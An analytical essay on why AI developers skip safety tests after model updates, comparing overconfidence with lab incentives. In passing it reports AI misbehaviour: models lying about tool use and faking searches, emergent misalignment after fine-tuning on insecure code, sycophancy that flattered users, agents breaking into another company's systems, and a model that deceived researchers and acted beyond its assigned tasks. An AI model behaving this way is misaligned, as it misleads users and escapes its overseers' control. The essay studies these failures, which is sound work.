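OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers forbidden content, teenagers, images, manipulation, health and false statements, as the August card did. It adds a section on alignment, which covers whether the models obey restrictions, heed warnings and avoid deceiving users, for instance when a search tool is broken. It also keeps the simulated mental health conversations that revealed the August decline and adds a new mental health benchmark.

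The October tests are therefore better at finding deceptive behaviour that an update introduces. But a developer running a new test for the first time has no earlier score to compare with unless it also tests the old model. A developer that often improves its tests has to keep retesting older models to learn what each update changed.

Updates can come only weeks apart. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists its recent system cards, includes another update to GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October, 22 days after the previous one. A laboratory study with human participants, which takes weeks, would hardly fit between two such updates. OpenAI's policy allows for this by requiring only automated tests of every covered model, with "periodic deeper dives" to check that those tests are still accurate. Between deeper studies, OpenAI has to rely on the automated tests or on older results.

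Anthropic's reasons for skipping tests resemble two of OpenAI's. For Anthropic's September 2026 update to Mythos 5.1, experts probed an earlier snapshot, much as OpenAI used near-final checkpoints. Both companies called the versions they tested "representative", and each company judges for itself whether that is true.

Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Mythos 5 is like OpenAI's reason for skipping the self-improvement tests, but it is safer because a model will probably pass a test for dangerous capabilities if a more capable model has passed it. OpenAI compared the August version of Sol with an earlier version of about the same ability, so a small unnoticed gain could have made it more capable than the earlier one. Anthropic's inference still depends on Opus 5 having no special strength in biology, though Anthropic did run automated biology tests, which would give some warning of one.

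Both companies ran many tests after these updates and gave reasons for skipping others, which does not fit a simple version of Panko's explanation. If overconfidence has an effect, it more likely affects which tests they skip and how they interpret the results.

### Whether the tested model is the one people use

Companies choose whether to publish system cards, and even a detailed card may not show exactly which model the company tested. An audit of 13 AI providers, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, found that none publicly documented the full link between the model it evaluated and the model it served.

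The August card shows how this link can be incomplete. OpenAI tested responses to forbidden requests without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, as it had for the July models. This is reasonable because it shows how the model behaves if those safeguards fail, but it means the tested system differs from the one people use. The cyber results come from checkpoints, and OpenAI does not say in the card what other training came after them.

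To document the whole link between the tested and served versions of a model, a provider would have to identify the exact weights it tested and list every later change to them. It would also have to state the system prompt, filters and numerical precision for both versions. Customers would need a way to tell which version was answering them. Otherwise the provider could change the model without their knowing, and they would keep relying on the old test results.

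A provider may test every update and publish nothing, perhaps because the details would help competitors or attackers. The missing documentation found by the audit therefore doesn't show whether the 13 providers repeated all their tests or none of them.

Documentation can also arrive late. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. Although OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the change, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the update, is dated 27 October, 24 days later.

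A company can choose which results to publish. OpenAI did publish the decline in its self-harm score, which is some evidence that it does not hide bad results. But outsiders cannot tell how many tests a company ran and did not report, or how many updates it considered too small for a card. The argument about overconfidence matters most for those small updates, because a developer who is sure that a change is trivial has the least reason to test it or write anything down.

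## What developers can know about a change without testing it

Someone who edits a spreadsheet formula can read the old version and the new one. The program can also show which other cells depend on the edited cell. If the payroll total doesn't depend on that cell, directly or through other formulas, the edit cannot have changed the total, and nobody needs to check it again.

Someone who fine-tunes a language model cannot rule anything out in this way. If they compare the weights before and after, they see that many of the billions of numbers have changed slightly. No single weight represents politeness or refusing dangerous requests. The model also uses many of the same weights to write code and to comfort a grieving user, so training it on one task could affect the other.

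In Panko's experiment, only three of the 19 students who tried to correct their own faulty spreadsheets succeeded, even though they could read the formulas. Unlike a model developer, though, a spreadsheet builder can find out which results an edit could have affected.

### Two predictions about opacity

Developers who know that they can't see what an update did could be more careful, because they have little reason to feel sure that it did no harm. They would then probably test more than spreadsheet builders do, and Panko's explanation would fit them badly.

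Knowing how an update was made could also make developers less careful. If the training took an hour and used only a few thousand examples, all on one subject, a developer may assume that the update's effects are small. As in Kahneman's bat-and-ball problem, the developer would be answering an easier question, judging how much work went into the update instead of how much the model's behaviour changed.

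No study seems to have measured which of these happens. But the second kind of developer would be mistaken only if changes that look small can have large effects, and there is a good deal of evidence on whether they can.

### How well the old model's results predict the new model's

A developer who doesn't test a new model is in effect assuming that it misbehaves about as often as the old one. OpenAI has measured how accurate that assumption is. In June 2026 it published Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release.

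Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of behaviour, such as harassment and lying about what a tool had done, and the researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast. After the release, they applied the same grading to real conversations with the new model.

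The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but the forecasts came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

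Across the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the forecast was 10 bad replies per 100,000, the actual number would typically be about 15 or 7. Some errors were much larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

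The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened. All the figures are bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | Old model's rate (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
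| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |

The no-change forecast was off by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the 20 behaviours, too low for seven and too high for four. Its largest proportional error was for extremism, which became about five times as common but remained rare. Lying about tools had the largest absolute increase, about 142 per 100,000 replies. A service that sends a million replies a day would have had roughly 1,400 more of these lies each day than a developer who assumed no change would have expected.

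But the simulation did not do better overall. It was closer than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). Calculated from the published rates, the median error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 1.5 for both forecasts. Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation because it leaves out the behaviours for which "no change" was nearly right, and a developer does not know beforehand which those will be.

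So the old model's rate is a reasonable best guess, but an uncertain one. A developer who was 90% sure that each rate would stay within a factor of 1.5 would have been badly overprecise, because only nine of the 20 (45%) did.

Some of the differences may have had nothing to do with the new weights. The rates also varied from week to week while a single model was in use. The typical variation was larger than the typical difference between one model and the next, although the largest differences came with new models. Users' requests and OpenAI's system prompts changed over time. An old result can therefore become misleading even if nobody retrains the model.

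Ordinary tests did not always help much. Williams and colleagues also looked at OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They compared nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases, which gave 27 rates. Thirteen of these changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of only seven of those changes, about as many as chance would give, while the simulation predicted 12. Difficult prompts can still show how a model behaves in the worst cases, but a developer who repeats such a test may learn little about how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use.

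Deployment Simulation is a test, because someone has to run the changed model to get a forecast. It also cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that people outside OpenAI can use public conversations instead. Its forecasts were typically within about three times the real rate, but the errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours tied to using tools and working independently, so the method is not yet reliable for a customer who has built an agent.

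### Narrow training with wide effects

A new OpenAI model differs from the last one in many ways, so changes in its behaviour aren't surprising. It would be more surprising if training a model on a few thousand examples about one subject also changed its behaviour.

Researchers have known for some time that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2024 report by Qi and colleagues that this can happen even if the user doesn't intend it. It also cites Rim and colleagues (2025), who found that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models that use all their weights for every answer.

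In 2025 researchers found a stranger effect, which they call emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and gets code with a security flaw and no warning. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. But it also said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. It gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the time, while the original model never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after the same fine-tuning was about 50%.

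Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. A reviewer who read only the code could not have told this second harmless dataset from the harmful one.

In another experiment, the training data were just sequences of numbers. Betley and colleagues generated them by telling a model to be evil and asking it to continue number sequences, then removed the instruction from the data. Numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often, so a reviewer might have noticed something odd. The model trained on them gave misaligned answers mostly when a question was formatted like the training data, so a test with ordinary questions could have missed much of the problem.

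Fine-tuning may cause misalignment even when the data isn't malicious. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports fine-tuning models on aesthetic preferences and on a taste for toilet humour. About 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned, similar to the 4.0% that another study found after training on misaligned code. The comparison is rough because the rate depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off score.

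Researchers disagree about how often emergent misalignment happens. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley's team had chosen the eight questions behind the 20% figure because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models twice each on insecure code. Two very large models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. Three others did once, and seven never did.

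A developer who expected no broad effect would therefore have been right about most of these models. But in the three mixed cases, the two runs used the same data and method and differed only in their random starting conditions. A developer who tested the first run and found no problem could still have been wrong to assume the same of the second.

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that good training practice can avoid the problem. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, they could have stopped training before misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill they were teaching. However, the last safe point varied from step 8 to step 36 of about 40. They found it by testing copies of the model saved during training, so their remedy requires more testing. On another model, Betley and colleagues found little reason to think that stopping early would work.

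These results suggest that the visible size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on a model's behavior. The fine-tuning data covered a narrow subject and contained only a few thousand examples. Betley and colleagues also cite work that produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest addition this kind of fine-tuning can make to a model's weights.

A test that reports only one overall score can also miss the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that some can change a lot even when the overall rate is low. A company that wants a quick check after each fine-tuning run would do better to track several behaviours than a single misalignment score.

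In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes a similar problem at Anthropic. The company had trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones. AI companies use such models internally to measure dangerous skills. Anthropic's models also turned out to have some malicious tendencies, which the company had not intended.

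### Whether researchers saw it coming

Before announcing emergent misalignment, the team surveyed researchers who did not know about it. The researchers read a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. According to Evans's announcement, quoted in Boing Boing (2025), they found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans. When some people later said they had expected it all along, Evans pointed to the survey in a reply quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*.

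*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by another group of researchers, cites the survey as evidence of an "alarming gap" in the understanding of alignment. The survey, which Evans himself calls "little", is good evidence that experts can fail to foresee a serious side effect. It is weaker evidence that they are overconfident, because a single surprise cannot show that somebody is badly calibrated. To check calibration, the survey would have needed to ask for probabilities across many experiments, including ones with unremarkable results.

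In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI models, rather than people, for probabilities on more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset would significantly increase one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery. Most of the forecasters saw 100 of the training examples. On a set of questions where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time, which is about as accurate as guessing. Models that forecast how training would affect them did even worse.

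Chen and colleagues then built a better forecaster. An AI auditor searches the dataset for harmful patterns, and another step rates how consistently and how broadly the examples push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour has appeared after other training and how often the model already showed it. This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time.

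Whether that is good enough to skip a test depends on the price of the test. In the original mix of questions, about 22% of the answers were yes. Suppose the forecaster is right 70% of the time whichever the answer is. Of the cases it calls safe, the share that would go wrong is

(0.22 × 0.3) / (0.22 × 0.3 + 0.78 × 0.7) = 11%.

In the earlier example of a $50 million fault, the $1 million test was worth running if the chance of a fault was above 4%, so the developer should run it even if the forecaster says the change is safe. The $3 million test was worth running only if the chance was above 12%. Without a forecast, the 22% risk would justify that test, but with a favourable forecast the developer could reasonably skip it. Reading the training data can therefore help a developer decide whether to run expensive tests, although Chen and colleagues think forecasts need to improve before anyone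 relies on them in practice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

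OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

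OpenAI did test the combined model. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the model in a small experiment seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

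Unlike Panko's spreadsheet builders, OpenAI did test, but it trusted the results too much. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the update had made the model seriously sycophantic, and that a model without this fault would always pass the tests. Passing would reduce that chance to 1.1% if the tests catch nine in ten such faults, but only to 9.1% if they catch one in ten. A developer who mistook the weaker tests for the stronger ones would be too reassured, putting the chance at 1.1% instead of 9.1%.

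OpenAI also showed signs of overconfidence. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle", which is consistent with judging a change by how small it looks. But this belief seems to have affected what OpenAI told the public more than how much it tested. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have listened to the experts if it had expected a larger change.

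The two kinds of overconfidence need different remedies. A developer who trusts its own work too much should check how often similar updates have gone wrong. If it trusts its tests too much, it needs to find out what they miss, perhaps by training a deliberately sycophantic model and seeing whether it passes. OpenAI's response mostly addressed overconfidence in tests. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over warning signs about behaviour even if user experiments looked good. But when a self-harm score fell in August 2026, OpenAI released the model and again cited reassuring online experiments.

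The decision is also easy to judge too harshly in hindsight. Expert testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off, and most of those models may turn out fine. OpenAI would need a record of earlier warnings, and of how those models turned out, to know how much weight the testers' unease deserved.

### Developers' beliefs about their own speed

People can also be wrong about the effects of a change even after weeks of experience with it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who did a total of 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Whether they could use AI tools was decided randomly for each task.

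For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected on average to need 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed they had needed 80, but they had actually needed 119. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 102 to 139, but even 102 would mean the tools had saved no time. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting 61 and 62 minutes on average.

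The programmers did each task only once, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Similarly, a developer who chats with an updated model may find its answers fine, but won't notice if the old model would have given better ones unless they ask it the same questions.

The slowdown is probably out of date. In a follow-up by METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4% less for 47 new ones, though neither result was statistically significant. METR considers the data unreliable because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and it thinks the real gain was probably larger. The follow-up doesn't change the earlier finding that the programmers had misjudged the tools they were using at the time.

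Knowing about that finding may make people more cautious. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. When asked how much AI had increased the value of their work, METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR thinks this is probably because they knew about the earlier trial, though their work may also differ from other people's.

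The trial is only indirect evidence about safety. The programmers had not built or changed the AI tools, and they were judging their own speed, not the chance of a harmful fault. The trial also did not measure whether the most optimistic programmers checked their work less. It mainly gives some reason to doubt that experienced developers would notice what a change had done without testing it.

### Whether researchers can now inspect a change

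Some recent methods let researchers see part of what an update has done inside a model. Most of them analyze activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Betley and colleagues describe research on "persona vectors", patterns in the activations that correspond to character traits. Adding or subtracting such a pattern changes how misaligned the model is.

Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into simpler features that people can try to label. Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to find which features became stronger when they trained a model on tasks such as writing insecure code. One was a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. This is close to tracing a formula in a spreadsheet, because it links a change in one place to its effects elsewhere.

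*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes that this kind of training uses patterns the model already had. If so, a developer could look for the dangerous patterns once and measure them after every update. That might reveal a problem before it showed up in the model's answers.

Developers can also inspect the weights directly. Schreiber and Goldstein describe work by Fierro and Roger (2025), who could detect emergent misalignment during training without querying the model, by comparing the change in its weights with a direction known to produce misalignment. But Fierro and Roger studied models with up to 7 billion weights, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion.

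Most of these methods work only for problems that somebody has already identified. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by asking a model questions, and only then looked for the pattern behind it. A measure of sycophancy inside GPT-4o would have helped OpenAI only if the company had decided to monitor sycophancy, and it had not included even an ordinary test for that. Someone reading a spreadsheet, by contrast, can find an error they weren't looking for. A sparse autoencoder can also help people find unexpected changes by listing the features that changed most, but they still have to work out what those features mean.

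Misalignment can also stay hidden until something triggers it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study in which three methods for reducing misalignment all made it less common but left some of it tied to particular contexts, including harmless prompts. Activations and answers both depend on the prompt, so a developer who never tries the right prompt could miss the problem whether they check activations or answers.

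Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Evans told 80,000 Hours that this is currently useful for catching misalignment, because models sometimes state that they plan to deceive the user. But they don't always, and the reasoning can be too confusing to interpret. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service have even fewer options. They can't see the model's weights or activations, but they can read their own training data and test the result.

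Inspection could already help developers decide which updates to test most thoroughly. Before relying on it to skip a test, they would need to know how often it misses a harmful change. They could find out by inspecting past updates with known test results and counting how many of the harmful ones they would have judged safe.

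## How lab incentives could explain skipped tests

A lab can know exactly how risky an update is and still skip a test that society would want it to run. In the earlier example, the chance of a $50 million fault was 10%, and a $1 million test that would find the fault half the time was worth $2.5 million. But if the lab would bear only $15 million of the loss, the test would be worth $750,000 to it, so it would skip the test.

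Better calibration would not change the lab's decision. A lab that believed the chance of a fault was 2% would skip the test, and would still skip it after learning that the chance was 10%. It would run the test only if it bore at least $20 million of the loss or the test cost less than $750,000.

Overconfidence and incentives can also combine. This table shows what the lab does when the true chance of a fault is 10%:

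| Loss the lab bears | Believes 10% (correct) | Believes 5% | Believes 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Runs it | Runs it | Skips it |
| $30 million | Runs it | Skips it | Skips it |
| $15 million | Skips it | Skips it | Skips it |

A lab that would bear $30 million of the loss and puts the risk at 5% would run the test if someone corrected its estimate, or if it had to bear the whole loss. It skips the test only because it underestimates the risk and also bears just part of the loss, so there is little point in asking whether overconfidence or incentives are the real cause.

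A lab bears more of the loss from a fault when people notice the fault, trace it to the lab and make the lab pay. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI paid some of the resulting costs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for other unintended activity by its agents. A lab would probably bear much less of the loss from a fault that is harder to trace, such as slightly worse advice to people in distress.

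### Delay and competition

The cost of a test includes the money a lab loses if the test delays a release. If a test uses $50,000 of staff time and computing and delays the release by ten days, and each day of delay costs the lab $300,000, the total cost is $3.05 million. If the lab could run the same test alongside its other release preparations, without adding any delay, the test would cost only $50,000.

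Much of what a lab loses by delaying a release may not be a loss to society. When customers switch to a rival, the rival gains the revenue the lab loses, and society loses only what people miss by waiting for a better model. From society's point of view, a lab may therefore give too much weight to the cost of testing as well as too little to the benefit. It might be unwilling to wait ten days alone but support a rule that made every lab wait ten days, because no lab would then lose customers to the others.

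In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that testing had become less thorough and that the Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter. All three articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so they do not confirm one another.

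The report fits the incentive explanation, since OpenAI was trying to keep up with its competitors. But a company that was too sure of its models might also have cut testing, and automation can shorten a test without making it worse. The most informative detail is one current tester's view that the change was "reckless" and that OpenAI should be getting more cautious. At least some of the people doing the tests were given less time even though they were not overconfident.

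Releases have remained frequent. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within a month. When models are replaced sooner, the same testing delay takes up a larger share of the time each one is current. A two-week test takes up 4% of that time if a model stays current for a year, but almost a quarter if it stays current for two months.

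### What it costs to repeat a test

Some tests cost so little that neither overconfidence nor a wish to save money easily explains skipping them. Once researchers have working code for a published safety experiment, they can often rerun it on a new model overnight for less than $5,000. Suppose the experiment has only a 10% chance of finding a fault if there is one, and the lab would bear $15 million of the loss from an undetected fault. The experiment is worth running if the chance of a fault is above $5,000 / (0.1 × $15 million), or about one in 300.

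Staff time can cost more than computing. The original code may be incomplete or use different settings from the published experiment, and writing up the results can take longer than the engineering. If this work adds $20,000 in researcher time, the threshold rises to about one in 60. A lab that correctly believed the chance was 10% would still run the experiment, but one that believed it was 1% would not.

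A repeat that finds nothing new is also unlikely to be published, so ambitious researchers may prefer other work even if the repeat would benefit the lab. If a paper describing an experiment was in a model's training data, the model may recognise the set-up and behave differently, so someone has to build a new version. Trials with human experts and long simulated cyberattacks are far more expensive than repeating or rebuilding such experiments.

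OpenAI is willing to spend a lot on some kinds of safety work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's system for monitoring its models during training and testing, and estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. For $10 million of computing, that would be $2 million. A company that accepts such a cost is unlikely to skip a $5,000 experiment because of the computing bill, though it may skip it to avoid a delay or because nobody has time to run it.

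### When companies have to publish bad results

A duty to publish test results can make companies test less. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, used an economic model to explain why. Each company in the model sells a different product and can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. Customers cannot observe the harm, but they buy less of a product they expect to harm them. Some companies do not test, even though they all know the true odds and so are not overconfident.

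When disclosure is voluntary, a company that tests can profit from publishing good results and withhold bad ones, which makes testing more attractive than when it must publish whatever it finds. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, because it may not have tested. Their suspicion also encourages testing, because it lowers the profits of companies that have not tested.

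To see how large the difference can be, suppose a simple straight-line demand curve under which a company earns (10 − *h*)²/4 million dollars, where *h* is the harm in dollars that customers expect from each unit. One product in five causes $5 of harm per unit and the rest cause none, so customers with no other information expect $1. The right-hand column assumes that half of all companies test, so customers expect $1.67 of harm per unit from a company that stays silent.

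| Company's profit, in $ millions | Must publish | May stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| After a good result | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| After a bad result | 6.25 | 17.36 |
| Average if it tests | 21.25 | 23.47 |
| If it does not test | 20.25 | 17.36 |
| Value of the test to the company | 1.00 | 6.11 |

Polinsky and Shavell show that, with this kind of demand curve, information is worth twice as much to society as to a company that has to publish it. Here, that would be $2 million to society and $1 million to the company. If the test costs $1.2 million, it would be worth running for society, but a company that had to publish the result would skip it. A company that could stay silent would run the test but hide the result one time in five. Either rule can be better overall, depending on whether customers lose more from hidden bad results or from tests that companies never run.

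Strict liability can remove the conflict, because it makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Customers know they will be compensated, so they have no reason to care about the published risk, and the disclosure rule no longer affects the decision to test. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless. Companies in the model therefore take the required care and pay nothing. Customers are not compensated and still care about the published risk, so a duty to publish still discourages testing.

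Regulators could also require the tests themselves. Polinsky and Shavell think this would solve the problem if regulators knew which tests to require, but doubt that regulators know enough. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier rider. A fixed list of AI safety tests could have similar gaps.

The model leaves out harm to people who are not customers, an omission that matters for AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have been harmed whether or not it paid for OpenAI's models. Customers may give little weight to such harm when they choose an AI model, so a good test result would attract few of them.

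A lab might refuse even a free test if a good result brings in few customers and a bad one forces the lab to delay a release. In the model, no company would refuse a free test, because on average it gains from knowing the result. Let *B* be the cost to the lab of having a bad result on record. The test is then worth *p* × *d* × (*L* − *B*) to the lab, before subtracting its price. With *p* at 10%, *d* at 0.5, *L* at $15 million and *B* at $20 million, the test is worth −$250,000.

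### OpenAI's decision to slow down in August 2026

OpenAI does not seem to have avoided bad news in this way in August 2026. It ran internal evaluations of Astra, a model it had not yet released, and concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Because of this finding, OpenAI's own policy required it to slow down work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

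This is only moderate evidence that OpenAI would publish any bad result, because a finding that a model may be dangerously good at hacking also shows customers and investors that the model is powerful. OpenAI would get no such benefit from publishing a finding that a model deceives its users.

Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) of the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development because of safety concerns.

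OpenAI's pause shows that competition does not always prevent a lab from slowing down, but it came after the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in was evidence that faults were more likely than OpenAI had thought, and it also drew public attention that would have made another failure more damaging to the company. OpenAI may therefore have paused because it corrected its beliefs or because its incentives became stronger, and the pause does not show which. The pause was also mainly meant to secure the places where OpenAI trains and tests its models, and only partly to test the models again.

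In September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, soon after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Gangwar reports that in internal tests the new version failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. According to KFBK News Radio's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's safety standards. If OpenAI had relied on its test results from GPT-6 Astra instead of testing the new version, it might have released a model with these problems.

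Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). The cancellation is better evidence than the statement, because OpenAI gave something up by cancelling. However, the public hears about cases like this because OpenAI ran the tests, and if a lab skips a test for commercial reasons, there is no bad result to report.

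### What departing staff said

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

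*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson as writing that his colleagues are smart and "try to make good choices". He considered staying to push for changes in staffing and culture, but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". Spreadsheet builders also blamed time pressure when Powell and colleagues asked what kept them from doing better work.

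Part of Robinson's criticism fits the overconfidence explanation better. Bot Mutiny reports that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. People who have not worked where rare failures are disastrous may underestimate how often such failures happen. But he stressed "stronger incentives for safety" from outside the company as the remedy, which would be an odd choice if he thought mistaken beliefs were the main problem.

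OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. It said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The August pause and the September cancellation are examples. It also said it was strengthening security and working more with outside evaluators. The reply does not contradict Robinson's claim that staff had too little time, since a company can stop a few dangerous models and still rush the rest.

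Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left a few weeks before Robinson's essay and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Constantin reports that Altman backed the plan. We would expect both to support a joint slowdown if each company feared losing ground by slowing down alone. AI executives also signed a pledge with President Trump to introduce more safety controls, but the pledge is not binding, so it probably does little to change the consequences they face for skipping tests.

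These accounts make time pressure a credible explanation for poor testing. They are weaker evidence about any particular skipped test, because Robinson complained about the general level of care. People who resign in protest are also likely to be more worried than those who stay.

### Whose confidence matters

The person who builds a spreadsheet usually decides whether to test it and when to use it. In AI labs, some people change the model, others evaluate it, and senior staff decide whether to release it.

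Suppose an engineer thinks an update has a 2% chance of a fault, an evaluator thinks it has a 10% chance, and the test is worth running if the chance is above 4%. If the evaluator decides, the test goes ahead despite the engineer's overconfidence. A manager who hears only from the engineer would skip the test. A manager who hears from both and averages their estimates would get 6% and run it, but would skip it if the threshold were 8%.

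An engineer's confidence can matter even where others do the testing, because evaluators and managers depend on engineers to tell them what changed. An engineer who describes an update as a small fix may persuade them that it needs no test. A manager's confidence matters later, when a test has gone badly or an expert has doubts, as in the GPT-4o case.

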